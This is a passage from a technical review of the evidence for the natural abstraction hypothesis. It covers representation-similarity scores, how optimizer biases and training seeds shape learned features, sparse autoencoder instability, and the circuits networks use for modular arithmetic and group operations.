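where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the similarity scores within a family and between families. A d′ of 0 means that the score can't distinguish relatives from strangers.

| Similarity score | Differences it ignores | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | Rotation of the whole space | 3.95 |
| CKA | Rotation and uniform scaling | 3.91 |
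| Soft matching | Order of the units | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | Rotation, after fitting | 2.96 |
| Linear prediction | Any linear map from one model to the other | 2.09 |
| Two scores based on canonical correlation | Linear maps applied to both models | 1.55 and 1.02 |

Among the scores computed by fitting a map between models, more flexible maps made the model families harder to tell apart. Models of different designs may contain much the same information but arrange it differently, which would be consistent with the natural abstraction hypothesis because it doesn't require distances to match across models. Alternatively, the flexible maps may only be hiding real differences. Wu and colleagues leave the question open.

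When Wu and colleagues combined the scores into one, d′ rose to 12.42. Self-supervised convolutional networks unexpectedly grouped with self-supervised transformers instead of with supervised networks of their own architecture. But self-supervised models that learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture grouped with two hybrid architectures, so the paper's description of all the self-supervised models as one cluster is too simple.

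Both studies suggest that the objective can matter more than the architecture. Theoretical work points in a similar direction. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that training procedure and objective determine which kinds of agreement independently trained models reach reliably. (They also dispute part of the calibration result of Gröger and colleagues, and consider global convergence an open question.)

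### How wide is the variety?

Proponents can answer that the hypothesis was always about a wide variety of systems. Convolution would be the obvious explanation for a concept that only convolutional networks shared, but it is a much weaker explanation when transformers share the concept too. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* calls the evidence for convergence across architectures and kinds of data "already overwhelming", though it adds that researchers don't agree on what the models are converging to.

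Architectural biases can also reflect facts about the world. Engineers kept convolution because it works, and it works because a cat in the left half of a picture looks much like a cat in the right half. But engineers knew this fact and built it in, so finding it again inside their networks adds no evidence for the hypothesis. The reply that human categories came from experience is of limited use for the same reason.

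Training objectives are also a confound when they make models choose from the same list of outputs, such as 50,000 English word pieces or the thousand classes of ImageNet. A mind needn't use any such list, and the identifiability theorem applies only to models that share one. The general pressure to predict well isn't a confound, since practically every mind is under it.

The number of models and families in a study is a poor guide to how much the systems differ. Usama and Chang's models come from eight families, with different vocabularies and kinds of attention, but all of them are transformers trained to predict the next token. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) found that CKA could match the layers of two different architectures when other scores could not, but both architectures were convolutional.

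| Comparison | What differs | What both still share |
|---|---|---|
| Two sizes of GPT-2 | Depth and width | Design, objective, vocabulary and text |
| Language models from different companies | Vocabulary, details of design, some of the text | Transformer design, next-token prediction, much of the web |
| Self-supervised convolutional network and transformer | Architecture | ImageNet pictures, similar objectives |
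| Vision model and language model | Type of input, objective | Human choice of subjects, often the transformer design |
| Galaxy images and galaxy spectra | Type of measurement | The galaxies, training by gradient descent |

The lower rows provide better evidence, but they have the fewest studies or the coarsest measures of agreement. The systems compared so far do vary, but over a narrow range relative to what the hypothesis covers. Brains are the least similar to networks of the systems that researchers regularly compare with them. A more demanding comparison would include systems that learn to act instead of to predict or classify, programs that store knowledge as explicit rules, and learners produced by simulated evolution.

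All the artificial networks in the table also learned by gradient descent, which gradually adjusts weights to reduce an error. If gradient descent finds some solutions more easily than others, it could lead a convolutional network and a transformer to the same solution, and changing the architecture or the objective wouldn't reveal that gradient descent was the cause.

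## Optimizer bias and the preference for simple solutions

Many sets of weights almost always fit the same data equally well, and the training procedure determines which one a network learns. Networks trained by gradient descent could therefore agree because they share an inductive bias, which is a learner's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others.

A simple example is a network with only two weights, which multiplies its input x by a and then by b. If the right output is always 6x, any pair with ab = 6 fits perfectly, including a = 3 and b = 2. Each step of gradient descent changes a in proportion to b, and b in proportion to a, so with very small steps a² − b² stays constant. A network that starts at a = 2.24 and b = 0 therefore ends at a = 3 and b = 2, while one that starts with both weights at 0.1 ends with both at about 2.45, which fits the data equally well.

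In this example, the hidden value ax differs between the two networks only in scale. With many units, a network can also stretch or mix its hidden representation, as long as a later layer undoes the change. Braun (2025) studied such solutions in two-layer linear networks. These solutions all reach the same minimal error, but they differ in their RSA scores, their sensitivity to noise, and how easily a linear classifier can read information from the hidden layer.

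### Two features that predict the label equally well

Solutions can also match on the training data and differ elsewhere. In the following invented dataset, the label always equals both the input A and the product of the inputs B and C.

| A | B | C | B·C | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |

A predicts the label linearly. B and C predict it only in combination, since each of them alone matches it half the time.

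Suppose each hidden unit computes z = aA + bB + cC and adds v(z + z²) to the output. The square contains the term 2bc·BC, which makes the product available. On the training data, the part of a unit's output that follows the label is

v(a + 2bc),

where a is the contribution of A and 2bc is the contribution of the product. Two such units are enough to fit the labels perfectly in either way, apart from a constant that the network can subtract.

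If all the weights start at 0.01, the first step of gradient descent changes a in proportion to v, which is 0.01, and b in proportion to 2vc, which is 0.0002. The weight on A therefore grows fifty times faster at first. As it grows, the error shrinks, leaving less for B and C to correct. Training ends with b and c still small. If the network receives an input with A = +1 and B·C = −1, its output is positive.

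Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, ran a larger version of this test. Half of a network's 32 binary inputs carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract. The other half carried a hard feature that required an XOR computation, the same kind of combination as B·C. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. The network still relied mainly on the easy feature when that one matched only 80% of the time, so it gave up some accuracy for a feature that was easier to learn. (It had only 256 training examples, which may have made the hard feature especially difficult to pick up.)

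They found a similar preference in convolutional networks that classified pictures of colored, textured shapes. When two features predicted the label equally well, the trained networks encoded color more clearly than shape, and shape more clearly than texture. The neglected feature was sometimes harder to read from the trained network than from an untrained one. A linear classifier could already read color best from untrained networks, then shape, then texture, so the preference doesn't come from gradient descent alone. The architecture and the random initial weights make some features easier to read before training, and gradient descent amplifies those.

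So if two networks both encode color, this may be because color was the easiest useful feature for both of them to find.

### A dominant feature need not matter more

Easy features can also take up most of a representation when the network has to learn hard ones. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two unrelated features through separate outputs. The easy feature was the value of one binary input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Both features had the same role in the task, and the networks learned to report both perfectly on new examples.

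To measure how strongly a network represents a feature f, they predicted the representation φ from the value of the feature and computed the share of variation that the prediction explains:

R² = 1 − (average of ‖W f − φ‖²) / (average of ‖φ‖²),

where W is the best linear predictor and the average of φ is set to zero. The easy feature explained far more of the variation in the last hidden layer. Its share even kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard feature. When the researchers kept only the two directions along which the representations varied most, the network still reported the easy feature perfectly, but it did no better than chance on the hard one. Recovering the hard feature took at least four directions.

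The hard feature was weakly represented but fully functional. Shifting a representation along either feature's direction flipped the network's answer about that feature without changing its answer about the other. The hard feature needed a smaller shift because it accounted for less of the variation.

Part of the imbalance came from learning order. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the imbalance shrank but remained. A network can also compute a hard feature in several ways, each producing a different pattern of activity, so a measure based only on the final answer misses some of the intermediate steps. When they counted every pattern in the four relevant inputs and also trained the hard feature first, the imbalance disappeared. It also depended on a feature's frequency and, in transformers, on its position in the output.

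One exception was a type of convolutional network that represented shape most strongly in pictures of single objects, although color was still the easiest feature to learn. Another was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. It gave the hard feature a slight advantage when combined with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, but the easy feature kept its advantage with plain stochastic gradient descent. *Representation biases* (2025) cites work that found similar biases in larger models trained on more natural data. In that work, simpler features also tended to influence the network's decisions more, so how strongly a feature is represented may match its importance more often outside controlled experiments.

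This imbalance can badly mislead a similarity score. Suppose two networks each encode two independent features. They share the easy feature, which takes up 80% of the variation in both, but their hard features are unrelated. If each feature is a simple yes-or-no property encoded along its own direction, their CKA is

0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

Now compare two networks that encode the same two features, but with the 80% and 20% shares swapped. Their CKA is

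2 · 0.8 · 0.2 / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.47.

The networks with the same features score half as high as those that share only one. These figures are invented, but Lampinen and colleagues found the same kind of reversal with RSA. Two networks that both computed hard features could look less similar to each other than either did to a network that computed only easy ones.

### Perfect alignment produced by the optimizer

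Gradient descent can also align representations when no solution uses simpler features than another. Ziyin and Chuang (2025) proved this in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* for deep linear networks, where each layer just multiplies its input by a matrix. In their model, fixed invertible matrices before and after these layers represent the rest of a larger network.

Their theorem compares two networks that may differ in width, depth, initial weights and fixed matrices. Both learn the labels

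y = Vx + ε,

where V is a linear map and ε is random noise unrelated to x. One network receives x in the form Z_A x and the other in the form Z_B x, with Z_A and Z_B invertible. This is a rough model of a picture and a caption that contain exactly the same information. Each network must be wide enough to represent V and must reach a global minimum of the objective described below. The theorem then says that every hidden layer of either network is perfectly aligned with every hidden layer of the other. All the dot products between inputs are the same up to a constant factor, which means a CKA of 1.

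Most perfect fits don't have this alignment. Multiplying one layer's weights by any invertible matrix T and the next layer's by T⁻¹ changes the hidden representation but not the output. The alignment must therefore come from how training selects among the fits.

Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, computes each step from a few examples instead of the whole dataset. Once a network has learned V exactly, the average step is zero, but individual examples still move the weights because their labels contain noise. To a first approximation, this has the same effect as minimizing

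average loss + η · average of ‖∇ℓ‖²,

where η is the step size and ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one example. Ziyin and Chuang consider the limit of a very small η. Among the perfect fits, this objective favors the one at which single examples move the weights least.

A two-layer network without the fixed matrices shows why this leads to alignment. Let h = W₁Zx be the hidden representation, so that a perfect fit requires W₂h = Vx. At a perfect fit, the second term of the objective is proportional to

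E‖ε‖² · E‖h‖² + E‖Zx‖² · E‖W₂ᵀε‖²,

where E denotes an average. The first part keeps h small and the second keeps W₂ small, but they can't both shrink because together they have to produce Vx. The best compromise fixes the shape of h up to rotation. Z enters only through the number E‖Zx‖², which affects the overall scale of h. Two networks that receive the same information in different forms therefore learn the same representation, up to rotation and scaling.

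The result no longer holds under weight decay, a common addition to training that penalizes large weights, because W₁ has to compensate for Z. Suppose the task is to reproduce two measurements, and one network receives the first measurement in units that make its values ten times as large. With weight decay and no SGD noise, this network's hidden representation is stretched by √10, or about 3.2, along that measurement, whereas SGD's own penalty produces no such stretch.

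Ziyin and Chuang list six changes that break perfect alignment.

| Change | Why the alignment fails |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | The hidden layers depend on the form of the inputs |
| Gradient flow (continuous training without noise) | Quantities like a² − b² stay constant, so the result depends on the initial weights |
| Different transformations of the labels | These change the target and the noise, which both shape the hidden layers |
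| Training that stops at a saddle point or local minimum | A network at a saddle point has learned only part of V |
| Extra features in one network's data | The networks encode different information if the labels depend on those features |
| The edge of stability | The loss around the aligned solution may curve too sharply for SGD to settle there |

According to Ziyin and Chuang, no experiment had yet confirmed the predicted effect of transforming the labels. Experiments have confirmed the main result in deep linear networks. *Neural Thermodynamics* (2025), which contains the original theorem, summarizes the idea as "Irreversibility enables universal representation learning", meaning that SGD's noise erases the influence of the starting point.

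This cause differs from the preference for simple fits that Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. All the perfect fits in the theorem compute the same function, so none is a simpler fit to the data than another. A CKA of 1 here reflects which of the equally good arrangements of a representation the optimizer reaches.

In tests of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the theorem is a confound mainly for scores that compare geometry. If a hidden layer is just wide enough for the task, all networks that fit the data perfectly encode the same information in it, and a linear map translates between them. They share this information because they learned from the same labels. SGD only makes them arrange it in the same way, which the hypothesis doesn't require. Engineers routinely use weight decay, so perfect alignment of this kind is unlikely in large models, even if a weaker version of the mechanism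 operates there.

### The same picture from two kinds of search

If gradient descent influences how networks organize what they learn, a different kind of search might produce a different organization. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared gradient descent with an evolutionary search, using networks from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking a pixel's position and returning a color. Visitors saw 15 pictures at a time and chose the ones they liked. An evolutionary algorithm called NEAT then mutated or recombined the networks behind those pictures, sometimes adding units and connections. This kind of search is called open-ended because it has no fixed target. For example, someone who started from a picture of an egg could switch to a teapot if one appeared.

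The comparison used pictures of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues rewrote each evolved network in ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then gave the same layered architecture new random weights and trained it by gradient descent for 100,000 steps to draw the same picture. The trained networks' pictures looked identical to the originals.

The network's only input is a pixel's position, so one picture shows its output for every input, and a similar picture can show the activity of each hidden unit. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) calls this a rare opportunity to see a network's entire internal representation. In the evolved skull network, left-right symmetry appeared in early layers, and separate units corresponded to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained copy, the hidden units showed an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appeared only in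 the output.

Changing one weight at a time also had different effects. In the evolved networks, one weight changed the height of the skull's mouth, another made the skull wink, and another swung the apple's stem from side to side. In the trained copies, such changes usually distorted the picture and broke its symmetry. Kumar and colleagues call the trained representations fractured, because a single concept is split across separate pieces, and entangled, because changing one thing also changes unrelated things. They call the opposite a unified factored representation.

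They checked two objections. The trained networks' disorder might have come from using the evolved networks' unusual activation functions, but trained networks with standard ones were disordered too. The trained networks might also have been well organized along directions that didn't line up with individual units, but a search for better directions found no such organization. Changing the weights in random directions still broke up the trained networks' pictures, while the evolved skull varied in a meaningful way.

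The evidence is still narrow. It comes from three pictures, and much of it depends on visual judgment, although Kumar and colleagues published all the weight changes, not just the ones they selected for display. A network that draws only one skull may also gain little from a general rule about skulls. Training used all the pixels at every step and had no label noise, so the mechanism in Ziyin and Chuang's theorem would not have selected among the perfect fits. People guided the evolutionary search, and they tend to like symmetry and recognizable parts, so human taste could explain some of the organization.

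Kumar and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the order in which features were discovered. Symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestors long before anything like a skull did, and later pictures built on it. NEAT alone doesn't seem to explain the difference, since a 2011 study found that it produced more bloated networks when given Picbreeder images as fixed targets. Kumar and colleagues also leave open whether training on many skulls would unify the representation.

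Their evidence from language models is only suggestive. GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed with the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese, as though it had separate procedures for the two. GPT-4 got both right. That could mean it had learned one general procedure, or just that its separate procedures covered more cases.

Later work complicates the contrast between evolution and gradient descent. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organized solutions, but only within a narrow range of depths and connection patterns. The disorder therefore depends partly on the architecture. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with AI models that can interpret images. In the resulting network that draws a skull, most weight changes altered the picture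 smoothly but didn't neatly control features such as the opening of the mouth. Open-ended search may therefore produce some of the organization without people, although this analysis covers only one skull. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) argues that well-organized networks retain more of what they have learned when they learn something new. Its well-organized networks also come from Picbreeder, so it adds little to the range of evidence.

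### Is the preference part of the hypothesis?

Wentworth could reply that a preference for solutions that gradient descent finds easily is no objection, because his hypothesis includes something like it. He restricts the hypothesis to systems produced by local selection pressures, which include processes that improve a system through small changes, such as evolution and gradient descent. He considers this condition stronger than requiring an abstraction to be useful to many agents, since local search can't reach every useful structure, but weaker than requiring that certain tasks be impossible without the abstraction.

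In the two-feature example, the product B·C is useful, but gradient descent from small initial weights does not learn it. Under Wentworth's definition, this is evidence against B·C being a natural abstraction in that setting. A skeptic would say the result only shows how gradient descent trains networks with small initial weights.

Researchers can decide between these readings by checking whether learners with different biases still agree. If they do, their agreement can't be due to a bias that only some of them have. Any bias they all share may be common to everything local selection produces, and the hypothesis allows for that. If the agreement disappears when the bias changes, the bias was probably the cause. A proponent could then save the hypothesis by restricting it to learners with that bias, but this would give engineers much less reason to expect human concepts inside an AI system,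 because brains may have a different bias.

Simplicity also depends on the learner. Color is easy for an image network because a single pixel can reveal it. Hermann and Lampinen cite work in which networks trained on ImageNet tended to classify objects by texture, while people used shape. Changing the training images reduced this difference. People and networks are both products of local selection, so local selection alone doesn't determine which of two useful features a system will rely on.

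The comparison by Kumar and colleagues is closer to the required test because evolution and gradient descent are both local searches. The two methods produced networks that organized the same picture differently. If this difference persisted in networks trained on thousands of varied pictures, it would be a serious problem for the claim that local selection leads to shared abstractions. The objection is much weaker here because each network learned only one picture.

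Networks that rely on different features can also have the same ones available. In experiments by Lampinen and colleagues, the dominant feature changed with the architecture and optimizer settings, but the networks learned the other features too. The hypothesis would predict that networks learn the same features, but these networks did so because the researchers chose the features and trained every network to report them.

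## How much learned features vary between training runs

The networks compared so far differed in data, architecture, objective or optimizer. The simplest test keeps these fixed and retrains the network with a different seed, the number that determines random choices such as the initial weights and the order of the data. Any difference between the features learned in the two runs therefore can't be due to those four factors. If the features match, the confounds discussed so far could all still explain the match.

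In seed tests, this makes disagreement stronger evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis than agreement is for it. Suppose, with invented figures again, that two runs agree 95% of the time if the hypothesis is true. Because the runs have so much in common, they would also agree 70% of the time if it were false. Starting from even odds, agreement raises the probability of the hypothesis only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70), or about 0.58. Disagreement lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.30), or about 0.14.

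A defender of the hypothesis can still explain disagreement between runs in three ways. The networks may have been too small to learn everything useful. Each run may also have learned a different part of the list of natural abstractions, which subclaim 1a allows. But if the list is short, new runs should increasingly learn features that earlier runs already learned. Finally, the method for finding features may be unreliable, and this accounts for a large part of the disagreement in language models.

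### Neurons, whole models and behavior

In 2015, Yixuan Li and colleagues compared individual units in image networks trained from different seeds and found that the networks reliably shared some features but not others. Groups of units often covered the same low-dimensional part of the activity space in each network, but the individual units divided it up differently. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) cites 2020 work that found curve detectors, with similar connections behind them, in the early layers of many image models. Single neurons recur much less in language models. In 2024, Wes Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found that only 1–5% of neurons had counterparts that consistently responded to the same text. This is weak evidence that the models learned different features, because a network can encode a feature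 along a direction that involves many neurons.

Training as a whole seems to vary less between runs. The PolyPythias project (2025) trained five sizes of the Pythia language model, with nine new seeds each, and found that the runs generally followed a very similar course, apart from a few outliers.

Networks with similar test scores can behave very differently. In 2019, Tom McCoy, Junghyun Min and Tal Linzen trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The senator called the judge" and "The judge called the senator," accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. All 100 copies started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in this last stage of training. The experiment therefore shows that networks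 with a common starting representation can learn to use it differently, but not that separate pretraining runs learn different concepts.

### An instrument with its own seed

Researchers who want to compare features rather than neurons often use sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that decomposes another network's activity into many rarely active features. If h is the list of numbers in one layer, the autoencoder approximates it as

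h ≈ z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + z_F e_F + b,

where each e is a fixed direction, each z says how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. The common TopK design keeps only the k largest z values and sets the rest to zero. For a GPT-2 layer with 768 units, the dictionary might contain 16,384 directions, with 64 active at a time. Training adjusts the directions to make the approximation as close as possible, and the hope is that each one will correspond to a concept the network uses.

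An autoencoder also starts from random weights, set by its own seed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its autoencoder training was robust when repeated with a second seed.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two larger TopK autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, Pythia 160M, using the same text in the same order. Only the autoencoders' initial weights differed. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity (1 if two directions coincide, 0 if they are perpendicular). They did this separately for the directions that detect features and the directions that rebuild the layer's activity. A feature counted as shared if both pairings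 gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Chance would almost never produce such a match, because two random directions in a space of 768 dimensions rarely have a similarity above 0.1.

Only 42% of the features were shared between training runs. The figure was 30% for Llama 3 8B, a larger model, with a dictionary of 131,000 features.

Many unshared features looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation predicted well where it would be active. The feature it was paired with in the other dictionary responded to characters inside longer words, often in languages other than English.

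Paulo and Belrose also trained seven more autoencoders, bringing the total to nine. About 35% of features still appeared in only one of the nine. That share fell slowly as they added autoencoders, and a curve that levels off above zero fit the decline significantly better than one that falls to zero. They conclude that an autoencoder's features are a useful way to divide up a network's activity, but that researchers should not treat them as the universal list of features the network "truly" uses.

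There was only one language model, which matters for the natural abstraction hypothesis. All the disagreement came from the autoencoders, so it can't be evidence that separately trained language models learn different things.

### Why the dictionaries differ

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, replied that better training choices make autoencoders much more consistent. They also paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, but used the average similarity as their score:

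consistency = (1/F) · Σ |cos(e_i, e′_i)|,

where e′_i is the partner of e_i. TopK autoencoders on Pythia 160M scored 0.80.

That figure is not comparable with the 42%. If half of the pairs had a similarity of 1 and the other half 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half of the features would pass the 0.7 threshold. Song and colleagues also selected the settings that gave the highest consistency. Still, the difference in scoring doesn't seem to explain all of the improvement, because about 83% of their pairs had a similarity above 0.58. Their dictionaries were half the size of those in the 42% result, and Paulo and Belrose found that smaller dictionaries overlap more.

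Features that are active more often also tend to vary less between training runs. In the experiments by Song and colleagues, features active fewer than about 2.4 times per million tokens had an average similarity of 0.51 with their matches from another run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequently active group.

A theorem gives some reason to expect consistency. If two dictionaries rebuild the right set of examples perfectly with at most k active features each, and no two different combinations of k features produce the same activity, then the dictionaries are identical except for the order and scale of their features. But the set in the theorem contains

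k · (F choose k)²

examples. For 16 features with 3 active at a time, this is 940,800. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the number has more than 350 digits. Real autoencoders also don't rebuild activity perfectly, so the theorem can't explain much of their consistency.

Simulations by Song and colleagues are more informative because the true features were known. They generated data from 80 features and trained autoencoders that could learn 160. The learned features had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true ones, but only 0.77 between two runs. The extra capacity lets several learned features represent one true feature, and how they do so varies between runs. With 800 true features and capacity for only 80, the two figures fell to 0.75 and 0.60. In both simulations, runs learned different features even though the data had a fixed set of true ones.

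In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared 96 TopK autoencoders trained on the same layer of GPT-2. For each feature in one autoencoder, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a feature with a similarity to it of at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. Longer training reduced instability only up to a point, and about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

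The unstable features have less effect on GPT-2's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones, because the unstable ones are active less often, and removing them still harmed the network's text prediction much less. The unstable features also tended to track surface patterns in the text. Automatic explanations mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones, while the word "phrase" appeared for 4% of the unstable features and 32% of the stable ones.

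Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that unstable features often come from different ways of dividing up the same region of activity space. They tested this on artificial data with 80 features that pointed in all directions of a 32-dimensional space and 20 that lay in a single plane. Autoencoders trained with different seeds recovered the first 80 almost perfectly. A learned feature from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the other runs, though the location of the plane itself was much more consistent across runs.

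Two runs that share a plane but choose different axes within it have the same information but not the same concepts, as with the blends of a gear's speed and temperature. Unstable axes don't show that a region has no natural ones, even though they look like a failure of discreteness (1b). The artificial plane contained 20 definite features that the autoencoders couldn't find.

The evidence for shared regions is weaker in GPT-2. The unstable features there spread over roughly 60% of the available dimensions, and any two regions that large overlap a great deal by chance. A classifier trained to recognize unstable directions in one dictionary worked almost as well on another. This is stronger evidence than the overlap, and it suggests that different runs produced unstable features in similar regions.

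### Measuring the instrument before the models

Suppose a researcher trains two language models with different seeds, fits one autoencoder to each, and finds that 40% of the features match. If two autoencoders fitted to the same model would share only 42%, the language models may hardly differ. If they would share 95%, the 40% match would be evidence of a real difference between the models. A study that fits only one autoencoder per model can't distinguish these cases.

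The remedy is to fit several autoencoders to each model and compare the feature overlap within a model with the overlap between models. Directions in two separately trained models have no common coordinates, so researchers have to match features across models by the texts that activate them. They have to match features within a model the same way for the two overlaps to be comparable.

The baseline also depends heavily on the kind of autoencoder. Gerasimov and colleagues compared several autoencoder designs with the same dictionary size on the same layer of GPT-2.

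| Design | Features active at once | Activity explained | Features in nearly all runs | Features in almost no other run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total activity | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK trained for several values of k | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

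The share of stable features ranges from 52% to 81%, although the network is the same in every row. The older penalty design is the most consistent but explains the least activity. Paulo and Belrose also found it more consistent than TopK on GPT-2, whereas Song and colleagues found TopK the most consistent on Pythia. The two studies used different language models, tuning and scores, so it isn't clear which difference reversed the order. Song and colleagues note that their penalty design had many rarely active features, which lowered its average.

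Autoencoders can create apparent agreement between features as well as hide real agreement. Paulo and Belrose describe a study that successfully matched autoencoder features between neighboring layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. They later learned from the autoencoders' developers that every autoencoder had started from the same seed, and they suspect that the matches depend on this. Reusing one autoencoder seed for two language models could produce misleading matches in the same way.

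As a further check, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and the share of stable features fell sharply. Automatic explanations of the features could still score highly, so a convincing description of a feature is poor evidence that another run would find it. Recurrence across autoencoders is better evidence, but recurring features may still be peculiar to one language model.

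### Networks that learn to add

Small networks avoid most of these difficulties because researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm. Chughtai and colleagues studied networks that learn to combine the members of a group, which in mathematics is a set with a well-behaved rule for combining any two members into a third. (Chan is also an author of the 2023 review of Wentworth's work.)

The simplest example is clock arithmetic, where numbers start again from zero after reaching n. Earlier work by Neel Nanda and colleagues had examined a network that learned to add this way with n = 113. The network places each number on a circle, which it goes around at some frequency k, and adds angles instead of numbers. Its score for a possible answer c is roughly

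score(c) = Σ_k cos( 2πk(a + b − c) / n ).

Every term reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. A wrong answer may give a high value at one frequency but will usually give a low value at another, so a handful of frequencies is enough to identify the right answer.

Chughtai and colleagues generalized this to any finite group. Their networks represent each member a by a matrix ρ(a), with ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab), and multiply matrices instead of adding angles. Mathematicians call these matrices a representation of the group, a different sense of the word from the one used elsewhere in this field. Each group has a short list of basic representations.

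For the 120 ways of shuffling five objects, the network they examined most closely used two of the six nontrivial representations they tracked. One records only whether a shuffle takes an even or an odd number of swaps, and it appeared after about 250 passes through the data. The other uses four-by-four matrices and appeared after about 50,000 passes. These two accounted for about 85% of the variation in the network's output scores, and removing the rest of the variation did not worsen its performance.

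Other runs used the same kind of algorithm, but the seed and training settings affected which representations they learned, how many, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues take this as evidence for "weak universality", in which networks follow common principles but implement them somewhat arbitrarily. The result counts against "strong universality", in which networks trained in similar ways develop the same features and circuits.

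Stander and colleagues later challenged even the common principle. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), they analyzed networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a different mechanism. For clock arithmetic, Zhong and colleagues found two circuits, which they named the clock and the pizza. The clock adds the two angles, while the pizza averages the two points on the circle, and the average lies in the direction halfway between them. Training settings influence which circuit appears, and one network can contain both.

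McCracken and colleagues argue that all these circuits for clock arithmetic are versions of one algorithm, related to the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem describes how remainders can identify a number. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13.

With n = 66, a unit with frequency 11 computes cos(2π · 11a/66), which equals cos(2πa/6), so its activity depends only on the remainder of a after division by 6. With n = 67, the activity no longer repeats exactly every six numbers, but adding 6 to a still changes it very little, so the unit responds similarly to 0, 6, 12 and 18. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows the answer down to one of these sets, and several frequencies together leave only one number.

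They also proved a bound on how many frequencies a network needs. For n = 113, it implies that with six random frequencies, there is a 90% probability that every wrong answer scores at least 10% lower than the right one. For n = 1,130, eight frequencies are enough. In trained clocks, pizzas and simpler networks, the number of frequencies grew with n about as slowly as the bound predicts.

### Choosing the level of description

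Two networks can add correctly using the same algorithm but different frequencies, so whether they agree depends on whether we compare their algorithms or their frequencies. When n = 113, there are 56 possible frequencies. If each network used six chosen at random, the two would have 0.64 frequencies in common on average, and the chance that all six matched would be about 1 in 32 million.

| What the researcher compares | Do two networks that can add agree? |
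|---|---|
| The role of each numbered unit | No |
| The frequencies | Rarely all of them |
| Clock or pizza circuit | Depends on the training settings |
| Narrowing the answer down with approximate cosets | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| The answers | Yes, by assumption |

Agreement is easier to find in the lower rows of the table, but it is also less informative. If proponents and skeptics of the hypothesis can choose the row after seeing the results, they can always report the outcome they favor, whether convergence or divergence.

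For mathematical tasks, a researcher could decide in advance to count a difference between runs as divergence only if no symmetry of the task turns one learned feature into the other. In addition modulo a prime n, multiplying every number by the same nonzero constant preserves sums, because s·a + s·b = s·(a + b). With the right constant, this turns any nonzero frequency into any other. The task therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these frequencies, and a difference in frequencies needn't count as divergence. For shuffles of five objects, no relabeling that preserves how shuffles combine can turn the even-or-odd representation into the one with four-by-four matrices. If one run learns the first and another run only the second, they have learned different facts about shuffles, and the rule would count this as divergence.

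The symmetries of photographs or English text are harder to write down. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two networks use the same algorithm without having to describe either network's algorithm. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behavior on the task. If both networks use the same algorithm, a network's representations should be no closer to those of its own variants than to those of the other network.

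One test compared six hand-written programs that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the programs sort the list, and two count duplicates. On a scale where 1 means indistinguishable, pairs of different sorting programs scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of one sorting and one counting program scored 0.01.

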